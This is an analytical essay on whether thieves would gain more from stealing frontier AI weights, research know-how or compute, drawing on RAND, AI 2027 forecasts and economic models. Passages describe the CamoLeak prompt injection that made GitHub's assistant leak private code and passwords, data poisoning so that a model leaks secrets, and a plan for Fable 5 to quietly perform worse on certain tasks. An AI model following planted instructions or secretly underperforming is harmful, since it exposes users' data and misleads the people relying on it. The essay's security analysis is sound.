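Dean expected American companies to reach weight level three during 2026, and the available evidence suggests they are close but probably short of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December, in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level three. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026)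 places them below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at that level.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic wrote in its own August risk report that its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. Dean thought insiders would make level three hard to reach.

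Dean expected secrets to be protected only to level two by the end of 2026, and nothing since then suggests this was too pessimistic. Hacktron, the small Indian firm that got into OpenAI's internal code in July, had far fewer resources than a crime syndicate. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes three people working with a commercial AI model.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reviewed their own forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and judged that the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", had mostly not come true. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research that summer and directs most new chips to one site. The three said they were not China experts but thought they would have heard if anything like that had happened. DeepCent has almost all of China's computing power by August 2027 in the scenario,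 but a real thief whose chips were split among rival companies would get less out of the same stolen weights.

They thought two other estimates about China had held up. They had put China six months behind. One composite of benchmark scores shows a gap of about four months, which they suspect is too small because no Chinese model seemed to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while IFP puts the gap at eight months. They still consider 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI computing power, though they don't have much data. AI was speeding up research much less than in the scenario, and they now think this is partly because it was helping less at the starting point than they had assumed.

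Nobody can score the theft forecast yet because the scenario places the theft in February 2027. The twelve-month climb to level five can't be scored before the end of that year. Outsiders also can't check how many employees see the most valuable secrets, or how many of them are spies. If no theft is reported in the spring of 2027, the forecast could still be right. Dean's respondents thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would take more than a month to find out, and it might then say nothing.

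### Later dates, and other forecasts

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that automates most human work, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this AI arrives in March 2027, a month after the theft. If it arrived later, the motive to steal weights would probably come later too.

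Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the authors' models before publication, expected a longer wait than the authors did because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. They note that the authors' forecasts lengthened towards their own during 2025 and shortened again in early 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, Kokotajlo moved his median for a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

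By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had advanced at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. These forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would push the dates back. The third author, Brendan Halstead, gave only a 60 per cent chance of the automated coder arriving by January 2030, so a theft could well come years later than February 2027 or happen before AI does most of the research.

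There are two other forecasts of weight theft, both rough. At a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, Dean's team asked participants whether a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed. People who attend such workshops have usually already decided that theft is a serious risk. The question also didn't mention research automation, so those who agreed weren't necessarily endorsing the scenario. Seventeen of the 27 thought that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without both legal pressure and government help.

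The other forecast, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading company by 2027. The prediction doesn't specify that the thief is a state and gives no probability. The report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018. Of these, 33 came true, but only two of the ten in the latest batch did. If the victim discovered the theft but kept it quiet, the prediction would probably be graded as wrong.

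## The argument that what people know is still the greater prize

Both of those forecasts are about weights, but anyone who thinks a developer's know-how is worth more would expect the best spies to go after that instead. Aschenbrenner put secrets first partly because no weights worth stealing existed when he wrote. In their 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on the date. They compare what a thief can do with a finished model to what the same thief can do with the method behind it.

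### A model to run and a method to reuse

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that stolen weights are useful sooner, since a stolen technique is useless until the thief trains a model with it. But the thief can then use the technique on one model after another and adapt it to their own chips, while the stolen model goes out of date.

The dates strengthen their example, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers published the core technique in 2017, after testing it on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI described InstructGPT, a language model trained this way to follow instructions, in 2022. Any language model stolen in 2017 would have been obsolete by then, while the technique was just starting to prove its value. That is the strongest point in favour of know-how. But a thief who took the technique before publication would have waited years for a language model worth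 using it on, and by then everyone else could read about it too. The more valuable secret was probably the later, practical knowledge of how to make it work on a large model.

RAND calls this an insight's shelf life, meaning how long it stays useful and how long before somebody else finds it. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks, others perhaps for years. RAND says only that certain insights are "in some respects" worth more than any single model, and it does not estimate the damage from particular thefts.

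### Why techniques are harder to guard

The same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of them. The engineers who apply the recipe have to know it, and some of the staff who run the systems it depends on may have to know it too. Dean thought that the thousand or so employees with broad access at a leading company could probably reproduce the secrets from memory, so a rival could also get the secrets by hiring someone.

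A valuable technique can be simple. At a 2025 event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He also said that thieves might already be succeeding. He was asking for government help against espionage at the time, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound vivid.

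Researchers are used to talking about their work. At a conference dinner, a stranger who knows the field can draw out information with a string of harmless-looking questions, a technique intelligence officers call elicitation, and the researcher may never realise that one of the answers gave away a secret. Thieves can also record conversations secretly. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. They say the aim was to capture confidential talk about the company's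 AI technology. If the allegations are true, the engineer was after what people knew, since a hidden recorder cannot copy a two-terabyte file of model weights.

Small secrets can sometimes be kept. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner pointed to quantitative trading firms, whose staff told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's edge. Those firms mostly keep their secrets anyway. Secrecy is easier for them in one respect, because they don't have a tradition of publishing their research, while AI companies had one until a few years ago.

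### The expert study

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in person and ten who sent in their answers. It also interviewed eight experts individually. The project's catalogue lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights. Five of the six new ones rely on human sources or physical surveillance: former employees, elicitation, watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

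The experts judged whether each route they assessed was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and the researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into scores from one to five. Human routes, and others that rely on mistakes by staff, scored as highly feasible for every class, including an amateur with a few days and $1,000. This is more plausible given a 2016 experiment the researchers cite, in which hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information by looking around at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

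The workshop is decent evidence that insights are easy to steal, but not that they are worth more than weights, because the experts discussed what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defences would help. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, while eight came from security engineering or security leadership. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation and contains no scores, so nobody outside the project can see how closely the experts agreed, or how much easier they thought it was to steal insights through people than by technical means.

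### One kilobyte and two terabytes

Dean's figures of one kilobyte for the secrets and two terabytes for the weights differ by a factor of two billion, not the million Dean gives. A factor of a million would fit the theft of a 50,000-line training pipeline, which at 40 characters a line comes to two megabytes.

Either way, the difference in size matters for defence. A thief who wants to move two terabytes of weights in a month needs a steady 800 kilobytes a second, which a developer can look for or block. A technique described in one kilobyte could leave over the same month at one byte every 43 minutes, or be spoken aloud in about a minute. Capping the traffic that leaves a data centre, the main step towards protecting weights in Dean's forecast, does almost nothing to protect techniques.

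The kilobyte, though, is only the threshold that Dean set for a month's leaks, not a measurement. The weights are a single file, whereas a thief taking a kilobyte has to know which one to take, which a spy on the wrong team may not, and has to come back every month. The ratio also has no bearing on value. The combination to a safe is only a few digits long, but it is worth a great deal to somebody standing in front of the safe and nothing to anybody else.

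### When the product does research

In its comparison, RAND treats a stolen model as a finished product, but that assumption fails when the model can do research. Stolen techniques could still be worth more than the model, depending on how good the model is and what the thief already has.

In an invented case, a developer's unpublished techniques are worth a year of human-only research, and its AI gives it a research multiplier of five. The thief already has a weaker AI that gives a multiplier of three, and has enough chips to get the full benefit of either AI. The table shows the thief's progress from the day of the first theft, in years of human-only research.

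| What the thief steals | Day one | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The techniques, once | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 4 |
| The model, once | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| The techniques, every month | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Both, once | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 6 |

Stealing the techniques once is better than stealing the model for the first six months, because copies of the model need time to rediscover them. After that, stealing the model is better. The crossover would come after three months if the thief had no useful AI, and after two years if the thief's AI already gave a multiplier of 4.5, by which time the stolen model would be long out of date. A stolen model that gave a multiplier of 25 would redo the whole year's work in about two weeks. The case for stealing techniques therefore gets weaker as models get better at research, unless the thief's own models improve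 just as fast.

The thief who steals the techniques every month does much better, reaching six after twelve months. That matches the developer, which began a year ahead, but it depends on a spy who keeps reporting everything. This is the best argument for the value of know-how when research is automated, because a lasting source inside the company passes on whatever the company's AI discovers, and the thief doesn't have to run a copy of it. The table also overstates the stolen model's value by holding the developer's multiplier at five. In practice the developer would build better researchers, and the thief's copy would fall behind.

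One spy would struggle to pass on all of the techniques every month, because the compartments that RAND recommends are meant to stop anyone from seeing them all. A source who passes on only half is worth much less. Spies also get caught, while the developer cannot take back a copied model.

### Taking both

In the table, stealing the model and the techniques once is as good as having a spy report every month, because the techniques close the gap and the model keeps it from reopening. That calculation only adds the two gains. They overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, but each should also increase the other.

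The stolen model needs the developer's code to launch trial runs the way the developer does, and the recipe gives it a starting point. Records of failed experiments might help most. Experts told the RAND team that knowing what does not work is important, and published papers are a poor source for that. If nine out of ten trial runs fail, and the stolen logs let copies of the model avoid half of those failures, they need five or six runs for each success instead of ten, which saves time and experiment compute.

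Automated AI researchers could also help a thief use stolen techniques, which takes engineering talent. Copies of a good one could read 50,000 lines of unfamiliar code and adapt them to different chips, which would otherwise take a team of scarce engineers. If an open-weight model is good enough for this job, the thief doesn't need to steal a model to do it, so stolen techniques become more useful and there is less reason to steal weights.

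There are no public measurements of how much faster a model works with its developer's records than without them, so this argument rests on reasoning alone. The records probably help most when the model is a good researcher but not an extraordinary one. A model that could redo a year's work in two weeks would save only two weeks by having the records, though it would also save the computing power the experiments would have used.

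### When AI agents write the findings

Automation should close some of the routes by which secrets leak through people. Dean forecast that only about 100 people would have broad access to recent secrets by the end of 2027, and agents don't socialize at conferences or take bribes. A developer can also start a fresh copy of an agent for one compartment and delete its working notes afterwards, which it can't do with an employee's memory.

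But the findings still have to be stored where people and systems can read them. The trillion tokens a day in Lermen's estimate come to roughly four terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights in Dean's comparison. Nobody could sneak that much out every day. The staff can't read it all either, so the company needs short summaries of what worked, and these are the small, valuable documents that thieves want. An agent that writes good summaries for management has already done the hardest part of a spy's job, which is finding the information worth stealing.

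The agents can also leak secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies worry about internal assistants that can read far more of the company's code than any one employee. An employee who isn't allowed to see a recipe might get it by asking the assistant, or the assistant might include part of it when completing a line of code. Outsiders can exploit this access too. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, which they named CamoLeak, in the chat assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker could plant hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal source code and passwords from other people's private projects.

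RAND's benchmark for insight security calls for some defences against this. At level two, developers should review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary. Level four bans coding assistants that send material to outside companies, but that doesn't help when the assistant is the developer's own model. An agent that handles the whole research loop needs access to the data, the architecture and the training recipe together. Splitting the work among agents with narrower access improves security but probably slows research.

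A spy in an automated company might look for an account that can query the agents rather than an employee who knows the recipe. The findings the spy gets could be worth more than they are today, because each may be the result of thousands of trial runs on the developer's chips. A thief who has only the model has to pay for those runs again.

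## The argument that computing power decides

A thief who lacks the computing power for the trial runs gets less from a stolen AI researcher than its owner does, even if the copy is perfect. Some people think this means the side with more chips will win whether or not anyone steals weights.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument there in an exchange with a user called tlevin. Habryka was very uncertain but thought compute would probably matter more than techniques or weights. If so, stealing a rival's model would be a little like counting its nuclear warheads, in that the thief would know what the rival had without becoming its equal. Habryka also thought a small group would gain little from a theft, because dangerous uses of the model would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, which is hard to buy in secret.

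Another participant objected that some dangerous uses need very little computing power. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only a few answers from the model. Automated research, though, needs chips for as long as it continues, so the compute argument applies best to a thief who wants the model to do research.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, applies the argument to countries. A lab with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements, and Anthropic expects this effect to grow as models do more of the research. It writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on chip exports, so it has a commercial reason to say this. But the research group Epoch AI came to a similar view in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It concluded that companies with a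 tenth of the leaders' compute could narrow the gap by using their chips more efficiently, but probably not close it. It added that automated research could widen the gap, because the leaders can run more copies of the best models. A rival that stole the weights would have the better model but would still lack the chips to run as many copies.

### The same model on a fifth of the chips

tlevin illustrated this to Habryka with a numerical scenario. A company or country, X, has built Agent-GPT-7, which can automate 90 per cent of AI research. With X's compute, Agent-GPT-7 can train a much better Agent-GPT-8 in four months, which can then train Agent-GPT-9, a more or less superintelligent model, in another four. X's rival, Y, obtains the weights of Agent-GPT-7 but has only a fifth of the compute, so each step takes it 20 months. Without those weights, Y would have built a similar model 18 months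 later.

On these figures, X finishes in month 8. Y finishes in month 40 if it has the weights and in month 58 if it doesn't. The theft saves Y 18 months, but Y still finishes 32 months after X. X could put four fifths of its compute into safety work and still finish in month 40, at the same time as Y.

But the danger that tlevin saw was in the ranges around these figures. X thinks each of its own steps will take between two and eight months, with 80 per cent confidence. Y knows less about X and puts it at one to 16 months. For Y's steps the ranges are five times as long: 10 to 40 months in Y's estimate and 5 to 80 in X's. Because the ranges overlap, tlevin expected both sides to think that Y could easily win, and to be frightened of losing. (tlevin used the range for one step as if it covered both. Two equally fast steps would take Y at least 10 months on X's estimate, not 5.)

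Overlapping ranges make a win for Y look more likely than it is, because Y wins only if it is lucky and X is unlucky. The estimates below assume that each range is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that a slow first step means an equally slow second one, and that X's and Y's times vary independently. If Y has the weights and X goes at full speed, Y has about a 9 per cent chance of finishing first. If X gives half its compute to safety work and takes twice as long, Y's chance is about 22 per cent. Without the theft, Y's chance would be about 4 per cent even against the slower X.

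The first two figures are probably a little high, because both sides are running the same model on the same problems, and a problem that turns out to be hard slows them both. Counting only the uncertainty they don't share gives about 4 per cent at full speed and 16 per cent at half speed. Sixteen per cent is a large risk for X to accept for the sake of safety work. So tlevin's worry that the theft makes it more dangerous for the leader to slow down still holds, even though the thief would probably lose. Habryka doubted that keeping the weights secret would help, because rivals who can't see each other's models may race harder.

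### How labour and compute combine

Does a fifth of the compute really mean a fifth of the speed? Part of the answer depends on how far research labour can stand in for experiments. Economists often use this formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

F = [a·L^r + (1 − a)·K^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here F is total research input, L is research labour (human or automated), K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The key quantity is s, the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by s per cent. At s = 0, labour and compute must be used in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At exactly 1, r is zero and the formula becomes L^a·K^(1 − a).

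Suppose that a is 0.5, K stays fixed, and L and K are expressed as multiples of their present amounts, so that both start at 1. With ten times the labour and s = 0.5, r is −1 and the research input F is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. The table gives F for other cases.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
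| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

A thief whose stolen model does the work of ten times their present staff would therefore get between 1.8 and 4.3 times their current research input, before accounting for the chips needed to run the copies. If s is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the current input.

The comparison between thief and owner is simpler and does not depend on s. Suppose both run the same model and divide their compute in the same way between thinking and experiments. A thief with a fifth of the chips then has a fifth of the labour and a fifth of the experiment compute. Each term inside the brackets is (1/5)^r times the owner's, and so is their sum. Raising the sum to the power 1/r gives the thief exactly a fifth of the owner's research input.

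When people did the thinking, a lab with as many good researchers as its rival but a fifth of the experiment compute would have had 33 per cent of the rival's research input at s = 0.5, 45 per cent at s = 1 and 52 per cent at s = 2. Once the same AI does the thinking for both labs, all three figures fall to 20 per cent, because labour also comes out of the chip budget. Automation therefore makes compute more important, which seems to me the best argument on Habryka's side.

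A thief with no customers to serve can improve the ratio by putting all its chips into research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between running its products and doing research and development. With a fifth of such an owner's chips, the thief could reach two fifths of the owner's research input, and each of Y's steps would take 10 months.

### Estimates of the elasticity

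Although s cancels out when the thief is compared with the owner, it still determines how much a theft speeds up the thief and whether a lead in automated research can keep widening. Nobody has measured s well for AI research.

One approach is to borrow a value of s from another industry. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that, if AI research is similar, progress on a fixed stock of chips would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. In response, Tom Davidson calculated in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that at 0.7, unlimited AI labour could make progress only about six times faster, and that the range of economists' estimates gives ceilings between 2 and 100. Davidson thought a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather doubtful, which would put s between about 0.83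 and 1.

Davidson gave several reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. The economists' data cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation could change it by a factor of many thousands. The data also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. And AI researchers can do things a factory can't, such as testing an idea on a smaller model or stopping a bad experiment early. These are good reasons to doubt the figure, but they don't establish a better one. Davidson put the chance of an explosive run of progress with a fixed stock of chips at 10 to 40 per cent and called the work a rough research note.

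Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate s from data on AI companies. They collected wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the rise in compute per employee shows how readily the companies substituted compute for researchers.

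The answer depended on how they counted compute. When they used the raw amount, s came out at 2.58, which would let AI labour make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, s came out at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because those models grew quickly and each experiment needed more compute. In that case, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company can also run more large experiments.

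Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate is that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical threshold of 1.

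Both later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper version would vary only the AI labour, and an even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company appears to have published such a test.

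Other work from this autumn leaves the question open. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't set off an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the inference compute that automated researchers need, but deliberately leaves out experiment compute.

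### From research input to speed

A fifth of the research input may still produce more than a fifth of the research speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a penalty on large efforts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. Its scenario also has compute quadrupling every year, while tlevin held it constant. The table reworks tlevin's scenario under each of these assumptions.

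| Assumption | X finishes | Y finishes with stolen weights | Y finishes without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed rises in proportion to compute (tlevin) | Month 8 | Month 40 | Month 58 |
| Quadrupling compute doubles speed | Month 8 | Month 18 | Month 36 |
| As tlevin, but both sides' compute quadruples yearly | Month 6 | Month 15 | Month 22 |

X still wins in every case, but its margin over the thief shrinks from 32 months to about 10. X could lose a 10-month margin much more easily through a mistake, a spy or a pause for safety work. The last row rests on a favorable assumption about Y's compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, but that the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year. A country under export controls will find it hard to keep pace.

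The same models can be used to test Anthropic's claim that a compute advantage compounds. Suppose two labs never learn from each other and one always has five times the research input. If a 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually yields 1 per cent better techniques, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the larger lab's techniques will end up five times as efficient. Because it also has five times the chips, its total advantage will be 25-fold. Chan and colleagues cite higher returns, between 1.2 and 1.9 per cent, which would make the techniques alone seven to 21 times as efficient.

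The real gap is much smaller. IFP's estimate of an eight-month American lead corresponds to a factor of about two in techniques, which suggests that ideas spread between labs faster than the advantage compounds. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggled chips and distillation, but published research and staff who change jobs must also contribute. If automated labs publish less and employ fewer people, the gap should grow, and stealing a model would be one of the few remaining ways to close it.

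### Who has the chips

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such estimates usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do as much arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes compute that Chinese customers use through the cloud.

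The range is wide partly because much of the supply is illegal. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. The smuggling figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent, generally legally, in foreign data centres.

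But the comparison that matters is between how many chips the thief can bring together and how many the owner has, not between national averages. It varies enormously depending on who the thief and the owner are.

| Owner | Thief | Thief's compute compared with the owner's |
|---|---|---|
| The whole United States | The whole of China | About a seventh |
| OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 | The whole of China, with about 2 million | Slightly more |
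| Anthropic | The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together | Less than a tenth, by 2025 spending |

So a Chinese national project that took over every AI chip in the country could have matched OpenAI at the end of 2025. This is the weakest point of the compute argument, and it is not visible in tlevin's fifth. But a takeover would mean shutting down most of the AI services used in China, and the chips are scattered over many sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The American side could also pool its chips. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a lab that suddenly needed more could rent it at home.

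China's own production is unlikely to change the ratio soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable high-speed memory that China will make in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. American policy could change the ratio much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would more than double the total that Epoch AI's figures imply for China. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened export controls. If computing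 power decides the outcome, export decisions matter more than the security of any one company's weights.

Even a thief with much less compute than the leader could run an enormous number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI does research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A seventh of that is still well over a hundred thousand, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. Most of these copies would be waiting for experiments, but the thief could do far more research than before. The compute argument is about who finishes first, so it offers little reassurance about what the loser will be able to build.

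### How a stolen copy ages

After a theft, the owner keeps improving its model, while the thief's copy stays the same unless the thief improves it. According to Cunningham and colleagues' survey of estimates, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year. Six months after a theft, a developer could therefore train an equally capable model with a third to three fifths of the original compute, and after a year with a tenth to a third. If a research multiplier of five made the slower trend five times as fast, the six-month figure would be about a sixteenth.

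How fast the thief can improve the copy also depends on chips. In tlevin's scenario, six months after the theft, X has finished Agent-GPT-8 and is halfway to Agent-GPT-9, while Y has completed less than a third of its first step.

Now suppose that Y steals the weights six months later. If it can get only an old copy of Agent-GPT-7, it finishes in month 46 instead of month 40. If it gets X's newest model, Agent-GPT-8, it has one step left and finishes in month 26, 14 months sooner than with the earlier theft.

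| Month of the theft | Newest model to steal | Y reaches Agent-GPT-9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent-GPT-7 | Month 40 |
| 3 | Agent-GPT-7 | Month 43 |
| 4 | Agent-GPT-8 | Month 24 |
| 6 | Agent-GPT-8 | Month 26 |
| 8 | Agent-GPT-9 | Month 8 |

Each month the thief waits, it loses a month, until X finishes a new model and the thief can save 20 months at once. A patient thief would therefore steal a model just after X finishes it. The table also shows that good security is worth most to X at the end. If X loses Agent-GPT-7 but protects the next two models, it keeps a lead of 32 months. If it protects Agent-GPT-7 but loses Agent-GPT-9 on the day it is ready, it has no lead, however many more chips it has, although those chips would still let it run more copies of the model.

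A thief who also took X's records in month 6 could do better still. X is halfway through its second step by then. If X's experiments and code let Y skip that half, Y would need 10 more months instead of 20 and would finish in month 16. The thief can also save time by improving the stolen model directly. A full training run can take three months or more on the leaders' chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly refining one model after its main training. A thief short of chips has the most reason to try this, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far the method can go.

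## The argument that theft is unnecessary: customer access and distillation

A rival that is short of chips might be able to rent an automated AI researcher instead of stealing one. Leading developers sell access to their models by the token, and a customer can give a model research tasks. When the developer releases a better model, the customer can switch to it that day, whereas stolen weights become outdated. The rival could also train its own model on the rented model's answers, which is called distillation. If these methods work well enough, an intelligence agency does not need to spend years getting into a data centre to steal the weights.

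Customer access and distillation both depend on the owner selling access to its best automated researcher, though, and in 2026 the leading developers have become warier of doing that.

### Renting the chips along with the model

A thief has to run a stolen model on its own chips, while a customer uses the model on the owner's chips and can use all of its own for experiments. Nathan Lambert makes a similar point about training data in his Interconnects newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* For a company that has money but can't buy enough chips, paying to use another company's model is one of the few ways to get more computing power.

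The formula for combining labour and compute gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the owner has 100 units of compute and uses half to run copies of its AI researcher and half for experiments. A rival with 20 units would have a fifth of the owner's research input if it stole the model. If it rents the model instead, it can use all 20 units for experiments, which is 40 per cent of what the owner uses for them. The table shows the rival's research input as a percentage of the owner's, with equal weight on labour and compute.

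| What the rival does | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals the model and runs it on its own chips | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rents as many copies as it could have run itself | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| Rents as many copies as the owner runs | 57 | 63 | 67 |

Most of the gain comes from renting far more copies than the rival could have run, so the gain depends on the price. Anthropic launched its public model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. At those prices, a copy that wrote 50 tokens a second all year and read ten tokens for each one it wrote would cost about $237,000. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000, and a person can't work around the clock. But a hundred thousand copies would cost about $24 billion a year. Few companies or governments could pay that, and any seller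 would notice a customer that large.

For anyone who has the chips, running a stolen model costs less per token than paying for access. RAND's 2024 estimate of the running cost, made for older models, is less than a tenth of what Anthropic charges for output. A customer's payments also go to the model's owner, which can spend them on more chips.

### What the owner can see, refuse and switch off

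A model's owner decides which tasks customers may give it. Anthropic automatically checks every request to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, along with files, search results and anything else the model reads, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The checks block suspected distillation and a narrow set of tasks in developing leading language models, including software for training across many chips, the design of AI chips, and kernels (small programs that each make a chip carry out one basic operation) for certain non-standard chips. A rival that can't buy Nvidia's chips and has to write software for other ones would want help with those kernels. When a check blocks a request, a weaker Claude model may answer instead.

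Anthropic first planned to limit this kind of help without telling the customer. The system card, a technical document published with the model, said that Fable 5 would become less effective at such tasks, according to an excerpt in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible (Willison, 2026). It said it had hidden them because users can probe visible limits, so hidden ones could be narrower. A hidden limit would be worse for a rival laboratory than an open refusal, because a team might spend months on trial runs based on slightly bad advice without knowing it. A thief with the weights can train away restrictions in the model and does not face the checks that run on the owner's servers.

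The list of blocked tasks leaves out much of the ordinary work of AI research, such as analysing results or writing code for a small trial. So in 2026 a rival could probably get a good part of an automated researcher's ability by paying for access. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of a serious research programme would get past the checks.

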